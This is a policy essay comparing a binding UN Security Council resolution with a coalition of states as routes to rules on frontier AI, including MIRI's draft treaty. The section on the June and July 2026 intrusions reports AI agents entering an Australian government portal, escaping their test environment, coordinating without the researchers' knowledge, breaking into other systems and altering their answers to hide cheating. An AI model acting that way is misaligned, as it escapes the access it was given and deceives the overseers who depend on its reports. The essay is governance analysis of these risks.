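# The UN Security Council or a Coalition of States: Two Routes to International Rules on Advanced AI

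## How the Security Council takes decisions and what a coalition outside it is

The United Nations Security Council is the fifteen-member UN body responsible for international peace and security. Its decisions bind every UN member, and five of its members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each block a decision by voting against it. States that want common rules against a shared danger can also agree on them outside existing institutions by forming an ad hoc coalition, whose rules apply to the states that join.

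Governments that fear what advanced AI could do may seek international rules through the Security Council or through a coalition of states. If the danger reaches every state, the question is which route could produce rules that the states building the technology would keep. Some governments would choose neither and prefer to control AI at home. Most of the disagreement is about who has to consent to a rule and who can then enforce it.

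Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Training and running these systems takes compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Misuse means people using AI deliberately to cause harm, for example to make biological weapons. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' and users' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council on 23 September 2026 that misuse and loss of control were the main risks of global scope, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). At the same meeting, Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, recalled that an autonomous AI agent had attacked his company earlier in the year. The attack fell short of loss of control because Hugging Face defended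 itself.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council's work, still called it hypothetical in *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (March 2026). But since September 2026, some official US statements have used the word for AI in general. An American text about "super intelligence" may therefore concern products already on sale, so readers have to check which meaning its drafters intended.

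### Seats, votes and the duty to comply

The United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty, gives five states permanent seats on the Security Council. The General Assembly, in which every UN member sits, elects the other ten members for two-year terms, and they cannot serve consecutive terms. *Security Council* (Mishra, 2026) lists the ten for 2026: Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia, which joined in January, and Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia, whose terms end in December. The presidency rotates monthly. AI is not a standing agenda item, so it has mostly come up when a president chose it as the theme of a meeting.

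Article 27 of the Charter sets out the Council's voting rules. Each of the fifteen members has one vote. A procedural decision needs the votes of any nine members. Every other decision also needs nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". The United Nations' *Voting System* explains that a permanent member blocks such a decision only by voting against it, which is the veto, although the phrase read literally would require all five to vote in favour. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain. China or the United States could therefore let a resolution on AI pass without endorsing it, provided that nine other members voted for it.

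A draft resolution needs nine votes as well as no veto. Even when the five permanent members agree, they need the votes of four elected members. Any seven members can block a draft by abstaining.

Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only in decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, the subject of Chapter VI of the Charter. This duty does not apply under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and the use of force. A permanent member can therefore veto a finding that its own conduct threatens the peace. This matters for AI because the companies at the frontier are mostly from the United States and China, which are both permanent members.

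Under Article 25, UN members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". They gave that consent when they joined. Canada has no seat or vote on the Council in 2026, but it would have to carry out a binding decision just as Liberia, which has both, would. Under Article 48, the Council decides whether all members or only some must carry out a decision. In either case, the duty falls on states. A binding decision would reach AI companies through national law, so it depends on governments to pass and apply that law.

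### Chapter VII in order

The Council's strongest powers come in a sequence. Suppose it wanted to halt AI training runs that use more than a certain amount of compute.

The Council would begin with Article 39, under which it determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". It cannot impose sanctions or authorize force without this finding. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and Security Council Report describes the finding as more political than legal. This gives members wide latitude, which they have used to cover dangers far removed from war, such as an Ebola epidemic. They have hardly begun to work out what the finding would require for AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* lists this as one of five practical gaps in how the Council deals with the technology.

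Before going further, the Council may use Article 40 to call on the states concerned to accept provisional measures, which do not prejudge anyone's rights. A temporary halt to one training run while inspectors establish the facts might qualify, though nobody has tried it.

Article 41 of the Charter covers measures short of armed force. These "may include" breaking off economic relations, cutting rail, sea, air, postal, telegraphic and radio links, and severing diplomatic relations. The words "may include" leave the list open, so a ban on selling AI chips to a state that went on training would easily fall under the article. The list also covers "other means of communication", and Security Council Report notes that some lawyers have cited this phrase as textual support for measures against digital networks. That would matter if the target were a data centre serving users abroad.

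The Council's last option is force under Article 42, which it may use if it considers that measures under Article 41 "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The words "would be inadequate" mean that it need not try sanctions first. Article 42 refers only to action by air, sea or land forces, including blockade, so whether it also covers a purely cyber operation is open to argument. A reading based on the article's purpose would let the Council authorise whatever form of force restores the peace.

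The forces would belong to member states, and since the Council does not have to call on all of them, a handful of willing states might carry out the whole operation. Such a group would resemble a coalition, but it would act on the Council's authority, which an ad hoc coalition lacks.

Any permanent member can veto each of these steps. It could accept that some AI development threatens the peace and still block sanctions, or accept sanctions and block the use of force.

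### Resolutions, statements and debates

News reports often say the Council has "acted" on a subject when it has only discussed it, so it helps to know what the Council can produce.

A binding resolution contains decisions under Article 25. A non-binding resolution makes recommendations. It urges, encourages or calls on states to do something, and a state that ignores it breaks no duty created by the resolution. One resolution can contain both decisions and recommendations, so lawyers read it clause by clause. A recommendation on a matter of substance needs the same nine votes as a decision and can also be vetoed.

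A presidential statement is a text that the president issues in the Council's name after all fifteen members have agreed to it. It is not put to a vote and is not binding. Getting all fifteen members to agree can be harder than getting nine votes. According to Security Council Report, Estonia consulted the other members on a draft statement after the Council's first open debate on cybersecurity in 2021, found them divided over how international law applies online and over the risk of pre-empting work in the General Assembly, and did not pursue it.

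A debate or briefing need not produce any text. In an open debate, states outside the Council may speak but not vote. Members also meet informally, often under what diplomats call the Arria formula, which lets them hear outside experts without holding an official meeting. Between 2016 and 2025 the Council held 23 meetings devoted to technology, and by Security Council Report's count nearly two-thirds used this format.

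Meetings may still have some effect on the law. The NYU Center on International Cooperation argues that when states repeatedly invoke an idea such as "meaningful human control" in debates, they contribute to customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and what they believe the law requires. That may be right in the long run, but custom usually needs years of consistent conduct as well as speeches, so it would be a slow way to make a rule for a technology that changes by the month.

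As of the end of November 2026, the public record shows no Security Council resolution devoted to AI. In March 2026, Security Council Report counted only one Council text on technology as a subject in its own right, the presidential statement of October 2024. That statement, written by Switzerland, concerns scientific developments in general and commits the Council to take them into account more systematically.

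The closest thing since then is Resolution 2832 of October 2026, on the use of digital technologies to harm children in armed conflict. It passed by fifteen votes to none, with more than 90 states as co-sponsors, according to Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Greece drafted it, and the Greek ambassador, Aglaia Balta, told the Council that it aims to protect children from harm in the digital environment, not to regulate the technical side of digital content. In Newsbeast's account, it mostly expresses concern, calls on states to act and encourages them to invest, which is largely the language of recommendation. The vote shows that the Council can agree on a text about technology when the subject is narrow and the victims are children, but it is weak evidence that the Council could agree on rules for frontier AI.

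Speakers from 85 states and six international bodies took part in the Council's open debate of 24 November 2026 on resolving conflict in an era of rapid technological change, according to Huế ngày nay's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026). Neither that article nor VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use* (2026) mentions an adopted text. Greece and Latvia, with eight other Council members, had just set up an informal group of experts on technology, peace and security, according to El Balad's *مجلس الأمن يبحث اليوم مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي والتقنيات الناشئة*. Its task is to study the security effects of new technology and exchange expertise, not to write rules. When Latvia took over the Council presidency for November, its ambassador, Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, said the Council does not intend to establish global regulatory frameworks for AI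 and left that task to the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.

### The General Assembly

The General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each and no veto. Recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting, so the Assembly could pass a text on AI even if all five permanent members objected.

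The General Assembly can make recommendations to states, but it cannot order a state to stop training an AI model. It can bind the UN itself by approving its budget or creating new UN bodies. It used this power in August 2025 to set the terms of a forty-member scientific panel and an annual global dialogue on AI governance, as Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes. The United Nations Charter requires the Assembly to refer to the Security Council any question of peace and security on which "action is necessary". It also bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute or situation that the Council is already handling, unless the Council asks for them.

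Every state has an equal vote in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly cannot compel states to act. The Security Council can, but five states have a veto there. Much of the appeal of a coalition comes from this arrangement.

### Coalitions outside the UN

An ad hoc coalition differs from the Council in who joins, whom the rules bind and who enforces them. States join voluntarily on terms the founders set, and the founders can leave out a state that would obstruct them. The rules bind only members, legally if they sign a treaty and politically if they sign a declaration. Outsiders have no obligations under either, because they have not agreed in advance to accept the coalition's decisions, as UN members have agreed to accept the Council's under Article 25 of the Charter.

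The coalition's members enforce its rules themselves. They can use their own laws and courts at home, and the usual measures between states against outsiders, such as refusing to sell chips or closing their markets, as far as their trade treaties allow. The Charter forbids armed force between states except in self-defence or with the Council's authority.

States have already formed looser groupings on AI outside the UN. Security Council Report lists several, including the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety of November 2023, a US-led political declaration on military AI, and the summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023. These produced statements of principle, but none set up the common rules, with penalties for breaking them, that supporters of a coalition on frontier AI usually have in mind.

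Such a coalition could take two forms. In one, the United States and China would lead it together. Its rules would then reach most frontier AI companies from the first day, and the two governments could press other states to join. Getting them to agree would be difficult. If they did, they would also remove much of the obstacle in the Council, though France, Russia or the United Kingdom could still veto a resolution there, unlike a bilateral deal.

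Middle powers might instead form a coalition without the United States or China. Middle powers are states with real economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI, such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. They would not have to wait for Washington or Beijing, but their rules would not bind the two governments with jurisdiction over the most frontier developers, so they would need some other leverage over those governments or their companies. France is unusual among middle powers because it has a veto in the Security Council. The other three can vote there only when the General Assembly elects them to a term. South Korea convened the Council's first open debate on AI in September 2025, and its term ended three months later.

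## The case for a binding Security Council resolution on advanced AI

The case for a binding Security Council resolution starts from the claim that advanced AI endangers every state, including those that would stay out of a coalition. Scientists, company heads and UN officials have publicly defended individual steps of this argument but have seldom combined them into a call for such a resolution, even though the steps fit together well.

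### From a shared danger to a rule for every state

The argument begins with the fact that a dangerous AI system built in one country can harm people in all the others. An AI system is software, so it can act on any computer it can reach over a network, and people can copy it across a border in minutes. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council on 23 September 2026 that its members faced a threat that "none can contain alone" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). An essay in Persuasion in favour of a global moratorium on superintelligence argues that nuclear weapons are tools in human hands, whereas superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives outside anyone's control. If that is right, it hardly matters which country builds superintelligence first.

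The case for a binding resolution does not depend on catastrophe being likely. Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, told the Council that a risk of catastrophe is unacceptable whether people put it at 10%, 1% or 0.1%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, a 0.1% chance is an expected loss of about eight million lives. Roughly four in five people live outside the United States and China, in countries with little say over what frontier developers do.

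Another argument for a binding resolution is that one holdout can undo everyone else's restraint. How true this is depends on how likely each project is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten countries each run a project with an independent 2% chance of causing one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If nine of the ten stop, it falls to 2%, so a partial agreement would remove most of the danger. If each project instead carries a 90% chance, a catastrophe is nearly certain when all ten continue and still 90% likely when nine stop. People who expect any superintelligence built with present methods to escape control hold something like the 90% view, so for them an agreement that leaves even one project running would remove little of the danger.

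Competition makes a holdout more dangerous, even if the odds of disaster are lower, because a state that keeps training while others stop may attract their researchers, investors and customers and expand its project. Fear of this also discourages the others from stopping. Bengio told the Council that the companies describe themselves as locked in a race, but that they chose to race and could slow down. He added that governments shouldn't rely on them to do so. Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required, then said that managing the risks was too large a task for any one company, dpa-AFX reports.

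A treaty is poorly suited to rules that every state must follow, because a government that wants to host unrestricted AI training can decline to join. The Council can bind all 193 UN members with one vote, and no parliament has to ratify the result. It used this power in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups.

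Speed is another argument for using the Council. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* (2026), Amodei told Council members that if present progress continues, it will take only a year or two, perhaps less, to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in data centres. Negotiating and ratifying a treaty could easily take longer. A Council resolution would create the duty sooner, though it would not necessarily speed up the passage of national laws to apply it.

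No scheme for frontier AI can work without the United States and China, and both are permanent members of the Council. Its supporters can therefore present the veto as a useful test. A resolution that survives it has at least the acquiescence of the two governments that matter most, and a rule that either would veto would probably fail outside the Council too. According to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, Altman reminded the members that rival countries had cooperated before over a powerful new technology. The veto argument is the weakest part of the case, because a government that abstains lets a rule pass without promising to make its own companies obey.

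Finally, the Council can make sanctions lawful. A state that cuts off another's supply of AI chips may breach its trade agreements. If the Council orders the cut, Article 103 of the Charter gives that order priority over other treaties. If the order bound all states, the target would also lose the alternative sellers who often weaken sanctions imposed by only a few countries. The Council can also authorise force, so its milder measures are backed by a lawful threat.

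### The intrusions of June and July 2026

For years, the claim that AI harm crosses borders rested mostly on reasoning about future systems. Two incidents in 2026 provided more direct evidence. Both involved AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own.

In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website and reached both public and non-public files. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed this in New York on the day of the Council's September meeting, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the site was a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the agent came from a model OpenAI was still training. OpenAI told the Australian government months later, in a message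 to a general email address, according to 444.hu's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026).

In July, OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. They had coordinated without the researchers' knowledge and also attacked OpenAI's own systems, 444.hu reports. Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to defend itself because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, The Indian Express reports. Bengio told the Council that, in recent incidents, agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had altered their answers to hide it.

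The Australian case is better evidence for an international rule than the July attack. In June, a system that an American company was developing entered Australian government computers, apparently without anyone's instruction. Australia has little control over how that company trains its models and had to rely on the company to learn what had happened. The July attack crossed from one company to another, but OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, so it did not clearly cross a national border.

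The July attack is more relevant to loss of control. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that, days before the Council met, a UN scientific panel concluded that the breach gave no assurance that people can reliably control such agents. This falls well short of a finding that people have permanently lost control.

Neither incident was close to the catastrophe that a resolution is meant to prevent. Press accounts describe intrusions and access to files but mention no injuries. The agents in both cases came from one US company, so better US regulation might have prevented both incidents. For the same reason, they are not evidence of what a holdout state would do once the others had stopped. They do support a more modest requirement that developers promptly tell the victim when their AI system has broken in.

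### What the briefers asked for

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that all four people who briefed the Council on 23 September wanted better information about AI incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted fast reporting and classification, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share information about new threats. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Delangue suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

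Bengio went furthest on everything else. He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. He thinks nobody should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. He wants governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. A company that trained a model without a licence would then break the law even if nothing went wrong.

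Amodei's three areas for agreement would require less of states. The first is narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop those weapons by any means, so a new agreement would add little unless it put duties on AI developers. Second, he proposed systems that states could use to evaluate frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Third, he proposed common global tests for misuse and loss of control, which he paired with the notification system.

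Altman asked for common standards for measuring what a model can do, assessing its risks, judging whether its safeguards suffice and preserving human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. IT之家 reports that each government would decide how to put the standards into its own law, and that Altman did not want them to entrench existing companies or favour one business model. Altman and Amodei both run companies that any such rules would govern. Their warnings about their own products are some evidence of sincerity, but a company may also prefer standards it helped to shape to a licence that a regulator can refuse.

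Delangue disagreed with the others about the biggest risk, which he said was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", Xinhua reports. He meant that attackers and defenders are unequally equipped, and that a few companies and countries hold power that everyone else lacks. He blamed science-fiction imagery and humanlike descriptions of AI for stoking public fear, and argued that fear was a bad guide to decisions. He called for wider use of open-source AI, which anyone can inspect and adapt. Hugging Face's business depends on sharing such models, so he has an interest here too.

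Delangue's objection matters for a Council resolution because licences could leave the most powerful models with the few companies able to afford them. Bengio and Altman share his worry about concentrated power. They disagree with him mainly about whether defenders can keep up with attackers who have the same tools. Hugging Face's success in July supports his view on cyberattacks, but much less so on new pathogens, because a vaccine takes longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

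### Who has asked for a binding resolution

None of the four briefers asked the Council to issue a binding decision. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Bengio urged binding international frameworks, but in his published text he refers only to "international agreements" and does not use the word "binding". Amodei spoke of agreements that all countries could support, which is nearly the opposite of a decision that binds states against their will. RMF24 notes that the meeting produced no international agreement or common limit on the pace of development.

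At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks within the next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. He repeated the idea at the Council's open debate that month and said that AI companies should answer for their products as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology do, as An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc* reports. He also asked for a "legally binding instrument" in that debate, but on autonomous weapons rather than AI in general, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*.

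Campaigners for red lines, meaning limits that no developer may cross, want binding rules, but in the form of a treaty. More than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, which asked governments to agree on binding limits, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has since called for red lines too, with independent verification in place of companies' own reports. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that he backed the campaign and that countries which distrust each other would need technology to verify any agreement, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). By the end of 2026, the campaigners want a UN resolution or, preferably, a joint statement by ministers that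 would open treaty negotiations, according to Blog Watch's *AI red lines*. Such a resolution would start talks but would not itself regulate anyone.

It is hard to find any government, UN official or prominent campaign that has publicly asked the Security Council for a binding resolution on frontier AI, and there is no official draft to assess. Even the people whose warnings support the case for such a resolution have not called for one. They may expect a veto, since the United States rejected a global regulatory scheme at the September meeting, or they may prefer a treaty, which every state could help draft.

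### An illustrative resolution

The text below is an illustration, and no state has proposed it. Most of its content comes from the briefers' requests, and its general form comes from Resolution 1540. It uses the verb "decides" in every provision meant to be binding.

The Security Council, acting under Chapter VII of the Charter:

1. *Determines* that the development of frontier AI without adequate safeguards constitutes a threat to international peace and security;
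2. *Decides* that every state shall forbid anyone on its territory to begin a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations without a licence, and shall require independent experts to review the system's safety before training and again before deployment;
3. *Decides* that every state shall register the data centres capable of such a run and admit international inspectors to them;
4. *Decides* that every state shall require developers to report a serious AI incident within 72 hours of discovering it, both to the committee below and to any state affected, and to preserve the full agent traces;
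5. *Establishes* a committee of all Council members, and a group of technical experts who shall inspect sites, publish findings of breach and advise each year on whether to change the threshold;
6. *Decides* that, if a state fails to correct a breach within 60 days of a published finding, all states shall stop supplying it with AI chips and data-centre services.

A text like this would be Council legislation, meaning a binding resolution that imposes general duties on all states with no end date, rather than responding to a single crisis. The finding in paragraph 1 covers only frontier AI without adequate safeguards. A broader finding, that AI in general threatens the peace, would cover ordinary software and give the Council a say over much of the world economy.

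Paragraph 2 uses compute as its measure because inspectors can look for it. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips need about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. A site with that many chips draws more than 100 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute, and they can spread a training run over several sites, so a fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models.

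The review before training matters because the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal came from a model still in training, so a check on deployment alone would have come too late. Amodei proposed a deployment check in a June 2026 essay, under which governments could block or reverse the deployment of models above a compute threshold if independent assessors found unacceptable risks. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) lists the four areas the assessors would examine: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. These areas would also suit a licence test.

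The reporting duty would be the easiest part to defend. If it had been in force, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia within three days of discovering the intrusion. If the committee kept a list of contacts, the notice would have gone to a named office instead of a general inbox. The duty would not help with an incident that the developer failed to notice, but investigators could still reconstruct it later from the preserved traces, which would also meet part of Delangue's demand for openness.

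The committee could easily become a bottleneck, because the Council's sanctions committees work by consensus and any one of the fifteen members can hold up a decision. Paragraph 5 therefore lets the experts publish findings without the committee's approval. States would probably fight over who appoints the experts, and over how much inspectors may see of data centres that also hold commercial and military secrets.

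Paragraph 6 would be the hardest for the permanent members to accept. If sanctions needed a new vote each time, the rule could be enforced only against states that have no veto and are not protected by a state that does. The draft avoids this by making the sanctions automatic, which gives the United States and China a strong reason to veto the whole resolution. The Council accepted an automatic return of sanctions in Resolution 2231 of 2015, on Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran could not veto it.

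## The case for a coalition of states outside the United Nations

A coalition could adopt automatic sanctions on the day its founders agreed to them. A government that disliked them could stay out, but it would have no vote to block the others. Most of the other arguments for a coalition follow from this one.

The founders of a coalition can write stricter rules if they already agree. A Security Council draft has to be acceptable to the least willing permanent member, so its wording is often vague. States that fear the same danger can commit to a numerical limit and let one another's inspectors in to check compliance.

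A coalition can also start small, because only a few countries control the supply of AI chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. According to MIRI, US companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the finest circuits, and Korean and American firms dominate the memory market. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could therefore cut most of the world off from AI chips, though China is slowly building its own supply chain. Taiwan is not a UN member and has no say in the Council's decisions, but a coalition could deal with it directly.

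A coalition can also reward states for joining by reserving chips, shared data centres and open markets for those that accept its rules. A Council decision binds every UN member from the start, so it offers no such reward. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites earlier research which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce them.

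MIRI thinks that if even one project reached superintelligence, the result would almost certainly be disaster. On that view, a coalition can start small but must eventually cover every state, which is why MIRI's own proposal is so severe.

### A halt led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles for such a coalition. Its authors, who work on MIRI's governance team, want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which step would produce such a system, so Article I also forbids activities that materially advance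 towards it.

Articles II and IV set the limits on training. Members would ban every run above 10²⁴ operations. The illustrative Council resolution in the previous section would instead require a licence for runs above 10²⁶, a threshold a hundred times higher. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that predate the agreement would have to stay below 10²³. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. The coalition could make exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

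Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than the compute used to train it, but no one can reliably predict those abilities before training.

Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. On optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could hardly complete a banned run. The coalition would also track each new chip from the factory to the data centre. Inspectors would use cameras and power meters to check whether chips were training new models or running old ones. If the inspectors couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

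Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They would allow lighter and more automated checks at sensitive military and intelligence sites. Governments would probably insist on this, but they would also be most likely to hide a forbidden project at those sites.

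Articles VIII and IX restrict research, which is the most unusual part of the draft. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, and sixteen H100s could train it in nine days. Because a limit on compute alone would soon stop working, members would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers and place auditors in selected organisations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, which is few enough to track. They admit that a handful of people trying a different approach on ordinary computers would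 be much harder to catch.

Critics may object that an agreement that tracks researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made, which would be worse. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but it is less persuasive to someone who expects slow progress and therefore sees surveillance as the more certain harm.

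### Who would run it

Article III gives control to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, though they may add other members. The Council decides by consensus, sets the budget and appoints the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, monitors training and proposes changes to the limits. The head of that body can tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect once the Council agrees on them. Coalition members outside the Council can only make recommendations.

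A coalition meant to avoid the Security Council's five vetoes would still give vetoes to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that no AI agreement can work without those two governments and that a small body can change the rules faster. The drawback appears in Article X, which covers challenge inspections, or short-notice visits to suspected sites. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call, but the United States and China must both approve the inspection. The United States could therefore block an inspection of an American site, and China could block one of a Chinese site, just as a permanent member under suspicion can block action by the Security Council.

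Scher and colleagues rely on US and Chinese intelligence services to fill the gap. The Coalition Technical Body must pass everything it learns to both countries, and members must protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. This might give the United States and China enough confidence in each other, but countries such as Canada or South Korea would still have to take much of it on trust.

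Under Article XI of the draft, a government accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence may sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centre. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, and other members promise not to retaliate if it was proportionate. Whether any of this would be lawful is a separate question. Except in emergencies, a member should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, so even this draft keeps a role for the UN.

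A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice under Article XV and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all fifteen articles at once. MIRI's *Summary* sketches one possible path to adoption, without recommending it. The United States and China begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then set up secure channels between officials, share some information about their most powerful systems and warn each other of major training runs. Next they negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. The full agreement takes effect and other countries join only after these steps.

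The early steps would be useful on their own, but they leave training unrestricted, and Scher and colleagues give strong reasons against waiting. Once simply running a model is dangerous, controls have to cover the use of chips as well as training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. In August 2025 they thought existing models had not clearly reached that point. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did their damage while running, so a ban on new training would not by itself rule out another such break-in.

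### The problem of outsiders

The main objection to MIRI's agreement is that a country outside it could build superintelligence anyway. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. In either case, the cautious states would have given up their lead with little benefit.

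MIRI takes this objection seriously and adds that researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and that members could quietly send forbidden work there. Firms free of the rules could undercut competitors that obey them, and those competitors would then lobby their own governments against joining. Members would also have to monitor every country outside the agreement, which costs each member most in the early years, when there are few to share the expense.

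MIRI would deal with states outside the coalition mainly by restricting their access to chips. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and the chips outsiders already have would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also bar their citizens from funding, teaching or joining banned research anywhere in the world, and former AI researchers would get paid work in safer fields. To encourage states to join, the coalition would let members use its data centres for permitted purposes, with financial help for poorer countries. States that stayed out would lose customers for their AI services and might face sanctions.

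The chip argument is fairly strong as long as China is a member, since no other country is close to replacing the present supply chain. MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to make up the difference through better algorithms. MIRI is less convincing when it cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with holdouts. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, suffered severe sanctions and built the bomb anyway. The non-proliferation system survived that failure, but by MIRI's own reasoning a single failure would defeat a halt on superintelligence.

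### The analogy with wartime alliances

The agreement would have the United States and China inspect each other's data centres while they compete over almost everything else. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals have cooperated this closely in wartime. Athens and Sparta were competing for leadership of Greece when they joined forces against Persia in 481 BC. Russia and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War, nine years after fighting each other. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist the Japanese invasion. Winston Churchill, a lifelong opponent of communism, welcomed the Soviet Union as an ally as soon as Germany attacked it.

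MIRI prefers the analogy with a war alliance to the more common one with nuclear non-proliferation, which let the first nuclear powers keep their weapons and tried to stop the rest, because its agreement would stop the leaders in AI too. MIRI also doubts that deterrence would be enough. Some powerful people will believe that superintelligence can bring them unlimited wealth and power whatever the risks, so the coalition would have to make it impossible for them to build it. A war alliance also shows how much states will pay when they are frightened. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less.

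MIRI concedes that people might question whether the threat is clear, external or defeatable. It replies that the danger will become clearer, and hopes this will happen in time. It also argues that a data centre full of brilliant AI systems would not be so different from a hostile foreign power.

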